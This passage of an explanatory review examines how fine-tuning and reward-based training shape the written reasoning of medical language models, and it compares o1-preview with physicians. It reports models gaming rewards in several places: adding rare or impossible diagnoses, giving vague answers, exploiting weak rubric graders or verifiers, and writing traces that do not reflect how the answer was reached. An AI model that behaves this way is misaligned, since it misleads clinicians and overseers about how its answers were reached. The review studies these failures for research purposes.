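Reinforcement learning can also encourage copying, depending on what it rewards. *Med-R³* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) criticises fine-tuning for making models memorise solution paths, yet the first stage of its own reinforcement learning rewards a model for resembling reference reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Part of the reward is the number of medical concepts the two traces share, divided by the number that appear in either. If the reference mentions fever, abscess and a brain scan, and the model mentions fever, abscess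 and neck stiffness, they share two of four concepts, which scores 0.5. A model that reached the right diagnosis by a sound but unusual argument would lose some of this reward.

### Scoring the steps

Accuracy can rise while the written steps get worse. *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING??* (June 2025), by researchers at UC Santa Cruz, Stanford and Tongji University, tries to measure the two separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HuatuoGPT-o1's data, using fine-tuning on the reasoning traces, reinforcement learning on the problems, or both in sequence. They tested it on five medical benchmarks and used GPT-4o to split each trace into steps.

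Their Knowledge Index is the share of steps that agree with medical textbooks. GPT-4o picks out the factual claim in each step, retrieves a relevant textbook passage and judges whether the two are consistent. For a trace of t steps:

KI = (1/t) × Σ cᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if step i is consistent and 0 if it isn't. Four consistent steps out of five give 80%. A true but irrelevant statement counts as much as a useful one.

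Information Gain measures how much the steps help to predict the correct answer. After each step, a language model gives the probability of the correct answer, which the researchers convert into perplexity. By the usual formula, perplexity is P^(−1/N) for an answer of N tokens with total probability P. It equals 1 when the model is certain of the answer and grows as the answer becomes more surprising. The score is the average fall in perplexity per step:

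ΔI = (1/t) × Σ (PPLᵢ₋₁ − PPLᵢ)

Suppose the perplexity of "brain abscess" is 5 before the trace and 2 after four steps. The intermediate values cancel out, so the formula reduces to (PPL₀ − PPLₜ)/t, and the score is 0.75. An eight-step trace that ends at the same perplexity scores only 0.375. Information Gain can therefore fall because the traces got longer, even if they reduce perplexity by the same amount. A single step containing only "brain abscess" would score nearly 4, the maximum in this example, without any reasoning.

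A second model, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B, also supplies these probabilities. The researchers used it for every trace to avoid the bias of a model judging its own writing. The score therefore measures how much a trace helps another model guess the right answer, but doesn't show whether the model that wrote the trace used it to reach its own answer.

The main finding is that fine-tuning raised medical knowledge but lowered Information Gain, while reinforcement learning alone raised both. In the paper's text, the Knowledge Index is 49.7 for the untrained model, 63.4 after fine-tuning and 60.2 after reinforcement learning, and Information Gain is 0.39, 0.22 and 0.42 respectively. The results table has no rows for the untrained model or for reinforcement learning alone, and its figures for fine-tuning don't all match the text. The 0.22 equals the average of only three of the five benchmarks, whereas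 the table's average for all five is 2.347. Fine-tuning plausibly lowers Information Gain, since the researchers also saw fine-tuned models add redundant steps, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

The table does allow a comparison of fine-tuning with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It also covers a second Qwen model, which DeepSeek had already trained on traces from its R1 model, mainly in mathematics and code. These are averages over all five benchmarks:

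| Starting model | Medical training | Accuracy | Information Gain | Knowledge Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 52.8% | 2.347 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning, then reward | 60.0% | 2.348 | 64.2 |
| Qwen trained on R1 traces | Fine-tuning | 38.1% | 2.249 | 56.5 |
| Qwen trained on R1 traces | Fine-tuning, then reward | 31.5% | 2.309 | 54.3 |

Adding the reward improved Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by about 7 points, but neither step score changed much, so the two scores mostly did not reflect whatever improved the answers. On PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research papers, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 78.4% while the Knowledge Index fell from 59.7 to 55.0.

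The researchers think that the reward steers a model away from reasoning that contains false facts, without teaching it new facts. They illustrate this with a patient who lost hearing after chemotherapy. The fine-tuned model chose carboplatin as the cause and described that drug's mechanism incorrectly, while the model with both kinds of training correctly chose cisplatin. The explanation is plausible for this one case, but a rise of 0.8 in the average Knowledge Index is weak support for it.

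The model trained on R1 traces did much worse in medicine, and rewarding right answers lowered its accuracy further. This resembles content specificity in doctors, because practice at writing mathematical reasoning did not make up for missing medical knowledge. The paper also concludes that fine-tuning improves medical accuracy more than reinforcement learning does, but its text reports 49.8% for both, so that conclusion needs better evidence.

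### Whether a reward adds an ability

The formula for A suggests a limit on what an answer-only reward can teach. If all eight responses to a question are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and training does not favor any of them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems for which a model most needs a new way of reasoning. On this view, the reward mostly reinforces what the base model could already do some of the time.

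Researchers test this by sampling many responses from the base model and measuring pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. If a model gives the right diagnosis in 5% of its responses, its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@64 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. Training that raised pass@1 from 5% to 90% would look like a huge improvement in accuracy, even though the base model could already produce the right answer.

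*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applied this test outside medicine, to several model families and training algorithms. It found that the base models could already produce all the reasoning paths of the rewarded models. With enough samples, the base models also solved some problems that the rewarded models no longer could.

The best medical evidence comes from *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (May 2025). Lin, Wu and Sun trained a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on MedCalc, a benchmark of calculations from patient notes. A typical question asks for a patient's stroke-risk score, so the model has to know the formula, find the right values in the note and combine them. The base model answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 41.3%, fine-tuning on about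 2,000 worked examples to 37.8%, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning to 52.0%.

The gains from reinforcement learning alone varied widely by type of question. Accuracy rose from 15.8% to 86.3% on physical measurements but stayed at 7.5% on converting a dose of one drug into an equivalent dose of another. The base model's pass@12 on the training questions predicted these differences with an R² of 0.91, though there were only seven categories. For dose conversion, pass@12 was 3.4%, presumably because the model didn't know the equivalences. The worked examples supplied them and raised accuracy to 75%, and adding the reward raised it to 80%.

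This fits the view that a reward improves how a model uses the knowledge it already has, and that missing facts have to come from elsewhere. When Lin and colleagues separated test questions by whether the training data had covered the necessary formula or concept, the large gains were on the covered questions. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) also supports this view. It used a reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on a single diagnostic task, and the model's score on the English MedQA questions went from 53.5% to 52.5%, so the reward had neither added nor destroyed much general medical knowledge.

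Liu and colleagues trained one version of AlphaMed only on questions that the original Llama model had answered correctly in all five attempts. This version still beat HuatuoGPT-o1 on MedXpertQA. Practice on questions the model could already answer seems unlikely to have taught it much new medicine. The researchers suspect that high scores on current benchmarks may not reflect genuine reasoning.

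But pass@k can mislead on multiple-choice questions. Random guessing among four options will produce at least one right answer in 16 attempts about 99% of the time. This complicates the results of *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (2026), which tested models on classifying medical images with up to 16 samples per image. Fine-tuning on medical data raised both ordinary accuracy and pass@k, while reinforcement learning often lowered pass@k. The paper suggests that the reward sometimes narrowed what the model could do, but pass@k would also drop if the model had only become less varied in its guesses. MedCalc mostly avoids the problem because many of its answers are specific numbers. For tasks with only a few possible labels, Lin and colleagues counted a question as one the base model could answer only if it was right repeatedly.

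Training can improve reasoning even when it only brings out answers the base model could already give. Imagine a base model that answers "abscess" in 5% of its responses to the headache case, whether or not the woman has a fever. After training, it answers "abscess" 90% of the time when she has a fever and 2% of the time when she doesn't. The base model could already give every answer, so pass@k with many samples would show no new ability. Yet the trained model now uses the fever, as a clinician would want. Detecting this change requires comparing the base and trained models on pairs of cases that differ in a single finding.

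Lin and colleagues found some indirect evidence of this kind of improvement. They trained models to predict from health records whether a patient would develop high blood lipids, then tested them on heart attack, high blood pressure and pancreatic cancer. The rewarded models transferred to the other diseases better than the model that had only copied traces. However, the predictions were yes-or-no, and the researchers warn that rewarding right answers on such tasks may favour shallow rules that work without sound clinical reasoning.

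Rewards may still extend what a model can do, despite the argument from eight wrong answers. As a model improves on easier problems, it may start to solve harder ones occasionally, and training can then reinforce those successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base version. This would matter for medicine if someone showed it on diagnoses that the base model never reached in hundreds of open-ended attempts, despite already having the necessary facts.

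### Training on wrong or irrelevant steps

If models learn to reason from the content of example traces, corrupting that content should eliminate the benefit of training on them. Researchers have tested this in settings where they can check every step automatically, which isn't possible in most of medicine.

*Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained small models from scratch on problems that a formal solver can solve. All the models learned from correct solutions. Some also learned from the solver's correct step-by-step traces, and others from traces unrelated to the problem. Adding correct traces worked much better than using solutions alone, but unrelated traces worked about as well as correct ones. Even models that had seen only correct traces sometimes reached a correct solution through invalid steps. Reinforcement learning then increased the number of correct solutions without making the steps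 any more valid.

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes a similar experiment with question answering. The researchers broke each question into smaller ones with checkable answers, then fine-tuned models on either correct or incorrect intermediate steps, again with correct final answers. The models that learned from incorrect steps did better than those that learned from correct ones. The paper also cites Dualformer, a model whose developers improved its solutions by training it on search traces with steps removed at random.

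A trace may help partly by giving the model more tokens, and so more computation, before it answers. Alternatively, the model may learn the general format of working before answering and fill it with whatever internal computation helps. In either case, a better score after training on good traces doesn't prove that the model learned the reasoning in them. This applies to HuatuoGPT-o1, whose best traces were also its longest.

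I expect corrupted traces to do more harm in medicine than in puzzles. A puzzle usually contains everything needed to solve it, whereas models can also learn facts from a medical trace, such as which drugs damage hearing or how two steroid doses compare. Performance on dose conversion jumped after fine-tuning on worked examples, which suggests that models pick up such content. But they could learn the facts without learning the inferences that connect them to a patient.

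An experiment could separate these possibilities by repeating the HuatuoGPT-o1 fine-tuning with three sets of traces of equal length. The first set would be the original traces. The second would pair each patient's correct diagnosis with a trace about a different patient, so the medical facts would be true but irrelevant to the case. The third would contain false medical facts. If the first two sets worked equally well on new cases, the models would be learning facts and format from the traces, but little about how to weigh one patient's findings. If the original traces worked clearly better, that would be much better evidence that copying written reasoning teaches some of the reasoning itself.

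## What rewarding right answers does to the written reasoning

Rewarding right answers usually makes a model more accurate, as the training experiments showed. It also changes the reasoning trace, even though an outcome reward doesn't depend on what the trace contains. The way training calculates and applies the reward explains why the trace changes and why it can get better or worse.

### How the reward reaches every word

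Suppose the model writes eight responses about the woman with the headache. Three end in "brain abscess", the reference diagnosis, and five end in "migraine". If correct responses get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, AlphaMed's training formula gives each correct response a score of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. Training then applies that score to every word in the response, which makes the words of correct responses more likely and the words of wrong ones less likely.

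*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this calculation, which is part of a widely used algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It argues that rewarding only the outcome reinforces mistaken steps that happen to precede a right answer and penalises good steps that precede a wrong one. For example, a correct response might contain the false sentence "The pus heats the blood flowing past it, which causes the fever." Fever actually comes from immune signals that make the brain raise the body's target temperature, but the sentence still gets +1.29, the same as the diagnosis. A wrong response might contain the true sentence "Fever is unusual in simple migraine", which gets −0.77.

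Training doesn't necessarily fill traces with false physiology, though, because it generally reinforces whatever appears more often in correct responses than in wrong ones. If all eight responses contained the sentence about pus, it would get +1.29 three times and −0.77 five times, which cancel out. If two correct responses and one wrong one contained it, the total would be about +1.81. Training tends to remove false steps that lead to wrong diagnoses, but it has no consistent effect on false steps that don't affect the answer. An outcome reward can therefore improve a trace that the answer depends on, but there is much less reason to expect it to improve a trace that the answer doesn't depend on.

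The same reward discourages a model from admitting uncertainty. "I can't tell without a scan" scores 0, just as a wrong diagnosis does, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) similarly suggests that some models learned to solve hard science problems by guessing an answer and then checking it because their rewards treated guessed and derived answers alike, but it doesn't claim to have shown the cause.

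Gui and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a verifier that checks whether each step uses only the evidence the question requires. Unsupported steps in a correct response get only a fraction of the usual boost, and supported steps in a wrong response get only a fraction of the penalty. If that fraction were 0.2, the sentence about pus would get about +0.26. On questions that combine facts from several documents, the method gave 4.7 percentage points fewer false answers than earlier reward methods and 1.6 points more correct ones. The method also changed the rewards for answering and refusing, so the step checks may not explain the whole gain.

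Unlike those questions, a vignette usually doesn't come with a known set of supporting facts, because two good doctors may reach the same diagnosis from different findings.

### Whose diagnosis counts as correct

In medicine, the reward usually compares the model's answer with what a person concluded, whereas a developer can test a model's code by running it. *Baichuan-M1* (2025), a report on a medical language model, describes taking reference diagnoses from sources such as textbooks and case histories. It gives high reliability as the main advantage of this kind of rule-based reward. The comparison may well be reliable, but it can't correct a mistake in the case history.

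The effect of wrong diagnoses in the records depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. If ten of 100 records give the wrong diagnosis, a model that identified every patient's real disease would score 90, while one that reproduced the doctors' diagnoses would score 100. If the errors were random, no model could predict them, and naming the most likely disease would still be the best strategy. But if doctors regularly recorded migraine for a certain kind of patient with an abscess, a model could learn to repeat that error and score higher. Where later scans or autopsies are available, basing the reference diagnoses on them would reduce this problem.

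Developers often use another model, called a verifier, to decide whether two diagnoses match, and it can make mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows mathematically that average reward can rise while performance on the intended task falls, if the model being trained learns to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes two ways models exploited a diagnostic reward. They added rare diseases to every case, sometimes including diagnoses that were impossible for the patient's sex, and they gave vague diagnoses that matched many diseases. The researchers then penalized contradictions and vagueness separately. The vagueness check uses the differential diagnosis from the original case, and it penalizes an answer that matches most of the diagnoses the doctors considered and rejected.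 For example, "infection inside the skull" would match abscess, but also meningitis and encephalitis, which the doctors had rejected.

These penalties make the final answer more specific and plausible. They don't check how the model reached it.

### Paying for visible thinking

Some developers add a reward for showing any reasoning at all. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ClinicalGPT-R1*, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on diagnoses from clinical records, using the same rewards as HuatuoGPT-o1. The model received 1 for a correct diagnosis, 0.1 for a wrong one, and 0 for any response with no visible thinking, even if the diagnosis was correct.

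A model that is right 70% of the time would therefore score 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.73 on average, if it wrote some reasoning first, and 0 if it gave the same diagnoses directly. The reward depends on whether reasoning text is present, regardless of what that text contributes to the diagnosis. Under this rule, a radiologist who recognised an abnormality at a glance would score 0 unless they then invented an explanation, which would raise the score to 1.

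The fine-tuning traces had a similar problem. Lan and colleagues had a larger model try to reason to each diagnosis, using several attempts and search strategies. If every attempt failed, they put the reference answer in the prompt and had the model write reasoning that led to it. A model could still learn useful medicine from these traces, but they are better examples of justifying a given answer than of working out a diagnosis.

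On 3,500 cases from seven medical specialties, ClinicalGPT-R1 diagnosed better than GPT-4o in Chinese and about as well in English. It also diagnosed better with reinforcement learning after fine-tuning than with fine-tuning alone. These comparisons measured diagnostic performance, so they don't establish whether the thinking text contributed to it.

In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Tarek and Beheshti (2025) penalised medical models for two forms of reward hacking, answering without reasoning first and using odd formats. The models' reasoning became better formatted, and their accuracy stayed good. But a model can pass a format check by writing, in the right place, the usual justification for the diagnosis it was already likely to give.

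### Measuring whether the answer depends on the trace

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two scores to measure how outcome rewards affect a model's written reasoning.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on its trace. The researchers cut the trace off after each token, make the model answer immediately, and compare the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full trace:

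CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here T is the length of the trace, pₖ is the probability of the answer after k tokens, and p_T is its probability after the full trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. If a model gives "brain abscess" a probability of 0.95 before it writes anything and that probability never changes, CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.10 for the first 80% of the trace and 0.95 after that, CIR is about 0.34 (using natural logarithms).

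Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether another reader could get the answer from the trace alone. The researchers remove the stated answer and give the trace to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. A trace that describes the fever, the headache and a walled-off infection would probably score 1. A trace consisting only of "Weigh every finding carefully and choose the best explanation" would probably score 0, because a reader couldn't name the disease from it. The score is lenient, since a trace can score 1 with important steps missing.

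Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzles and other tasks with automatically checked answers, such as geometry and rearranging tables of numbers. None of the tasks was medical. Accuracy improved with training, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was more or less fixed before it wrote the trace.

They then trained copies of the model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the reasoning models were on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than these copies. On tasks where at least one score was high, the reasoning models were about 18 points more accurate. This strengthens the case that CIR and SR measure something real, because the traces with low scores were also the ones that didn't improve accuracy.

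CIR did not fall on 21 of the 40 tasks, so the results don't show that outcome rewards generally damage reasoning. The results fit the calculation with eight responses, in which the reward has no consistent effect on steps that don't affect the answer. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. Traces that were important to the answer before training tended to remain important.

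Two changes to the training helped. One was to fine-tune the model on a few traces by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out, before rewarding it. The researchers did this for eight tasks with scores near zero. With no traces, CIR ended at about 0.05 and SR below 0.1. With 64 traces, CIR ended at about 0.4 and SR at about 0.65. Accuracy also improved, from about 30% with no traces to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

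The other change was to add CIR or SR to the reward for a right answer. Rewarding either one generally improved both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could cheat on SR by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also calculated a stricter version that removed any paraphrase of the question, and the improvement remained. Cheating on CIR seems harder to rule out, because a model could in principle learn to answer badly whenever someone cuts its trace short.

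Repeating this with vignettes would be useful. If reasoning steps help mainly with unusual combinations of facts, as Prystawski and colleagues' results suggest, rewarding correct diagnoses could improve the traces for those cases but leave the traces for familiar presentations with little effect on the diagnosis. Where CIR was low, doctors shouldn't assume the trace shows how the model reached its answer.

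### A second test with planted mistakes

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested twelve open models in a different way. They had OpenAI's o3 write plausible but flawed arguments for wrong answers and inserted each one at the start of a model's own reasoning. The model then continued from there. They counted a result as faithful if it met two conditions:

- The model's reasoning and answer took the same position, or the model explained why it had changed its mind. This had to hold both with and without the planted argument.
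- The planted argument changed the position of the model's reasoning or its answer.

Across 7,186 problems in areas such as mathematics, law and biomedical research, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. In most of these failures, the model changed its position after the planted argument without explaining why. For example, a model might go along with a false calculation and then give the right answer without mentioning the mistake.

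Han and colleagues also compared versions of two models that had gone through different stages of training. The table gives the share of faithful results.

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Outcome reward only | 58.7% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then outcome reward | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding a reward after fine-tuning was associated with a large drop in faithfulness in both models. But MiMo trained with the reward alone stayed within a point of the base model, so the results don't support a general claim that outcome rewards make traces unfaithful. The gap was similar on questions about biomedical abstracts, the task closest to medicine, where MiMo was faithful 41.6% of the time after both kinds of training and 69.6% after the reward alone.

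This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning before the reward helped, but the training was very different. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on at most 512 traces chosen to teach one kind of puzzle, then rewarded it on the same kind. Han and colleagues tested finished models that developers had trained on broad collections of problems. Whether fine-tuning protects the trace may depend on how closely the examples match the problems rewarded later, but neither experiment tests this.

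*RFEval* also penalises a model that spots the planted mistake, explains it and returns to its original answer. Such a model fails the second condition because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed position, yet a clinician would want this behaviour. Reinforcement learning may make models better at catching errors, which would lower their scores. This probably accounts for only part of the drop, since failures of the second condition were less common than unexplained changes of position. The model versions also faced somewhat different questions, because *RFEval* left out cases where a model already agreed with the planted argument.

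Rewarding models for appearing to reason step by step doesn't seem to solve the problem. The researchers applied a published reward for reasoning steps to outputs from four DeepSeek-R1 models. Outputs whose reasoning was consistent with their answer scored 0.63 on average, and inconsistent ones scored 0.67.

### Similarity to an expert's reasons

Medical researchers have tried to reward the reasoning more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether a scan is appropriate for a patient. They used about 1,800 examples from the American College of Radiology's guidelines, which give an expert justification for each rating.

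The process reward measures how closely the model's sentences match the expert's in meaning. For each expert sentence, a program finds the most similar sentence in the model's trace and scores the similarity. The reward is the average of these scores if the model's rating is correct and 0 if it's wrong. For example, if two expert sentences have best matches of 0.9 and 0.5, a response with the correct rating earns 0.7.

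The researchers report a rise of 18 points in macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives rare ratings the same weight as common ones. However, most of that came from giving the model the research evidence behind the guidelines:

| Training | Macro F1 | Reasoning score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and format rewards | 33.5% | 5.64 |
| Same rewards, with research evidence | 45.6% | 7.28 |
| Evidence and similarity reward | 51.6% | 7.67 |

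The similarity reward added 6 points of accuracy and about 0.4 to the reasoning score, which another language model assigned. On four medical conditions outside the training data, its advantage over evidence alone was 4 points. A much larger Llama model with no special training did better than either on those conditions.

A model could earn this reward by reciting the sentences that usually accompany each rating. Extra sentences don't lower the reward, because the program counts only the best match to each expert sentence. The program can also rate sentences as similar when they use the same words but have opposite meanings, such as "The benefit outweighs the radiation risk" and "The radiation risk outweighs the benefit." Tziakouri and Menolascina acknowledge that their reward may miss logical errors. Like the concept-matching reward in *Med-R³*, it could also undervalue a sound argument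 that the expert didn't use.

### Checklists and the models that grade them

A rubric reward scores a response against a list of what a good response should contain, such as "asks about recent ear infections" or "explains why fever matters". Another model checks for each item, so the response doesn't have to match a particular expert's wording. The rubric can also reward parts of a response that a single diagnosis doesn't cover.

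The result depends heavily on the grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with two graders: GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of judgements, and GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%. With the weaker grader, the reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. In medicine, among the rubric items for which the model had newly gained credit, the share that the panel considered wrongly credited rose from 39% to 65% during training.

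With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the reward closely tracked the panel's scores. So better grading prevents much of the exploitation. But even a perfect grader can only check whether the response contains the right statement. A model could learn to mention fever in every headache case because rubrics often include it, and then choose the diagnosis without taking fever into account.

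### Verifiers that look things up

In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier called Med-TIV to judge whether a medical reasoning trace contains an error. It can search medical textbooks and research abstracts before giving a verdict. During training, it received a reward when its verdict matched the label on the trace and its output followed the required format.

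Med-TIV selects among a model's answers without training that model. The model writes up to 32 responses, the verifier rejects those it classifies as faulty, and the most common answer among the rest becomes the final answer. On MedQA, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 61.0% to 75.3%. Voting alone, which takes the most common answer without using the verifier, reached 66.4%, so the verifier added about 9 points. For the larger Qwen2.5-32B, voting alone reached 75.3% and the verifier raised this to only 76.0%.

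These gains come from choosing better among the answering model's responses, without changing how that model reasons. Such a verifier could provide a process reward in later training, but then the verifier's own reasoning would matter. Med-TIV was trained with a reward for correct verdicts and, as its developers acknowledge, no supervision of its searches or intermediate steps. If most faulty traces in its training data ended in wrong answers, it could do well by answering the question itself and rejecting any trace with a different answer. This could be tested with traces that reach the correct diagnosis through one false step. A verifier that accepts the sentence about pus heating the blood would have the same weakness as the outcome reward.

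### Credit for useful questions

Other researchers reward the way a model gathers information. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained Google's MedGemma-4B on simulated patients. The model could ask about one finding at a time and then had to choose an action. The outcome reward was the value of that action minus 0.03 for each question asked.

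In a task about chest and abdominal pain, they also tried giving credit for each question that reduced uncertainty about the simulated patient's true risk. The credit is the fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, multiplied by a chosen weight. If two risk levels are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If an answer makes one of them 90% likely, the entropy falls to 0.33. With a weight of 0.2, the credit is about 0.07, which is more than the penalty for asking the question.

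| Training | Average score | Questions per patient | Moderate-risk cases with a near-ideal attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 2.5 | 26% |
| Outcome reward | 0.285 | 1.8 | 38% |
| Outcome reward and question credit | 0.313 | 2.1 | 67% |

The figures for the trained models are averages over three training runs. The last column gives the share of cases in which at least one of twelve attempts came close to the best possible score, so it doesn't show how often a single attempt would succeed. The ideal strategy asked about 3.9 questions under the same penalties for asking, so asking so few questions wasn't the best choice under the outcome reward. The model learned to ask fewer anyway, which worked well enough on common cases. Question credit improved the results, but the model still asked far fewer questions than the ideal strategy. The test set had only two high-risk patients, too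 few to say much about emergencies.

The weight of the credit also matters. In a task about adjusting a blood thinner, the model asked 1.2 questions at a weight of 0.03, compared with about 2.8 for the ideal strategy. It asked 2.7 at a weight of 0.1. At 0.2, it asked 4.1 and scored lower.

A model could earn this credit by learning a fixed list of informative questions. The simulator calculates how much each answer reduces uncertainty, so the model gets the credit even if it doesn't use the answer. The penalty for a bad final action should discourage this, but a model that asks the same questions every time and then takes a cautious default action may do fairly well on common cases.

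Question credit can also penalise a question that reveals something important and unexpected. Suppose the doctor starts out 95% sure that the woman has migraine, with abscess the only alternative, and the fever makes the two equally likely. Entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.69, so the credit for checking her temperature is negative, even though the doctor is right to become less certain. The credits for a whole conversation add up to the starting uncertainty minus the final uncertainty, so the model recovers the loss only if a later test settles the diagnosis. Informative questions still reduce uncertainty on average across patients.

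Calculating the credit also requires the true probability of every finding at every level of risk. Murphy and Saenz had these probabilities because they built the simulator, but nobody has them for real patients.

The third task was reviewing requests for repeat medication. Adding the outcome reward after fine-tuning the model on good sequences of questions raised its average score from 0.318 to 0.431 but cut its score on high-risk patients from 0.195 to 0.032. Question credit barely helped, with an average score of 0.415 and a high-risk score of 0.043. These results come from single training runs and a test set with only seven high-risk patients, but a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the drop.

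## Comparisons with physicians on complete cases

Researchers can give cases to the largest commercial models, without retraining them, and compare their answers with doctors' answers. Recent models do very well on complete cases, where someone has already gathered and written down the findings. Several studies also score the models' reasoning, but those scores are harder to interpret than the diagnoses.

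### An OpenAI model against hundreds of physicians

The best-known comparison, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science* in April 2026. It tested two OpenAI models, o1-preview from September 2024 and o1 from December 2024. Newer models had replaced both before the paper came out. OpenAI hides most of o1's reasoning trace, so the graders scored the model's final response.

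The hardest cases were 143 clinicopathological conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2021 and September 2024. After reading the case presentation, o1-preview listed possible diagnoses, and two physicians compared the list with the published answer. The model included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and listed it first in 52%. On 70 of these cases, o1-preview gave the exact or a very close diagnosis 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4 in an earlier study. It also outperformed a physician baseline on 101 cases.

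The researchers then asked which tests the model would order next, and graders judged that it chose the correct test in 87.5% of 136 cases. But its plans could be very long. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), gives the example of a patient with low phosphate, for whom the model suggested seven kinds of laboratory test, four kinds of scan, genetic panels and possibly a bone biopsy. Brodeur warned in a press release, quoted in TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work*, that a model might get the diagnosis right and still suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient.

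Three other experiments compared o1-preview with scores that physicians and GPT-4 had earned in previous studies:

| Test | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-ups of 20 Healer teaching cases, share with a perfect score | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | 28 of 80 (attending), 16 of 72 (resident) |
| Five management vignettes, median score | 89% | 42% | 34%, or 41% with GPT-4's help |
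| Six unpublished diagnostic vignettes, median score | 97% | 92% | 74%, or 76% with GPT-4's help |

The Healer cases come closest to testing reasoning. Each case has four stages. At each stage, the model summarised the problem, ranked the possible diagnoses and justified them. Two physicians scored the result on a 10-point scale that measures how well a clinician documents reasoning. A doctor who reasons well can therefore lose points for leaving steps out of the notes, while a model can easily write out every step.

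Another result from the same cases supports this reading. The researchers measured what share of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones that a doctor must consider, appeared in the list at the first stage. The median for o1-preview was 92%, which was not significantly higher than for GPT-4, attending physicians or residents. With only 16 to 18 responses per group, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. Still, o1-preview's large advantage in documentation did not come with a clear advantage in naming these diagnoses.

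Better writing is a less likely explanation for the management result, because 25 experts helped develop the scoring and the statistical model estimated a 48-point gap. But there were only five cases, and a long answer has more chances to mention something that earns a point. On the six diagnostic vignettes, the 20-point lead over physicians using conventional resources was not quite statistically significant.

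Brodeur and colleagues also tested how well o1-preview estimates the probability of a diagnosis before and after a test result. This comes close to measuring a step in the reasoning process, since weighing a finding means deciding how far it should change the odds. They compared the model's estimates on five primary care cases with those of 553 clinicians and with reference values that an expert panel had drawn from published research. Overall, o1-preview did only slightly better than GPT-4, but it did much better than both GPT-4 and the clinicians at updating the probability of cardiac ischaemia. The clinicians' estimates varied far more widely than either model's.

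### Whether the model had seen the cases before

Some of the journal cases are old enough that they and their answers may be in o1-preview's training data. Researchers usually check for this by comparing a model's accuracy on cases published before and after its training cutoff, which was October 2023 for o1-preview. Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference between its accuracy on the earlier cases (79.8%) and the later ones (73.5%).

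This check is weak because it includes few recent cases. The percentages imply 109 cases before the cutoff and 34 after it. A rough 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from −10 to +23 points, so the data are consistent with no memorization but also with memorization that substantially raised the model's score on older cases.

A date check also can't detect whether a model benefits from knowing the conventions of case conferences. A case from 2024 is new to the model, but it follows the same conventions as decades of earlier cases, including the preference for unusual diseases. A model that had learned those conventions would keep its advantage on new conference cases but lose it on ordinary patients.

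Unpublished cases protect better against memorisation. Researchers have never publicly released the six diagnostic vignettes, to keep them out of training data, and o1-preview did very well on them. But GPT-4 had already scored 92%, which left little room to show improvement. The study's best check uses hospital records, which are private and were not written for teaching.

### Real records from an emergency department

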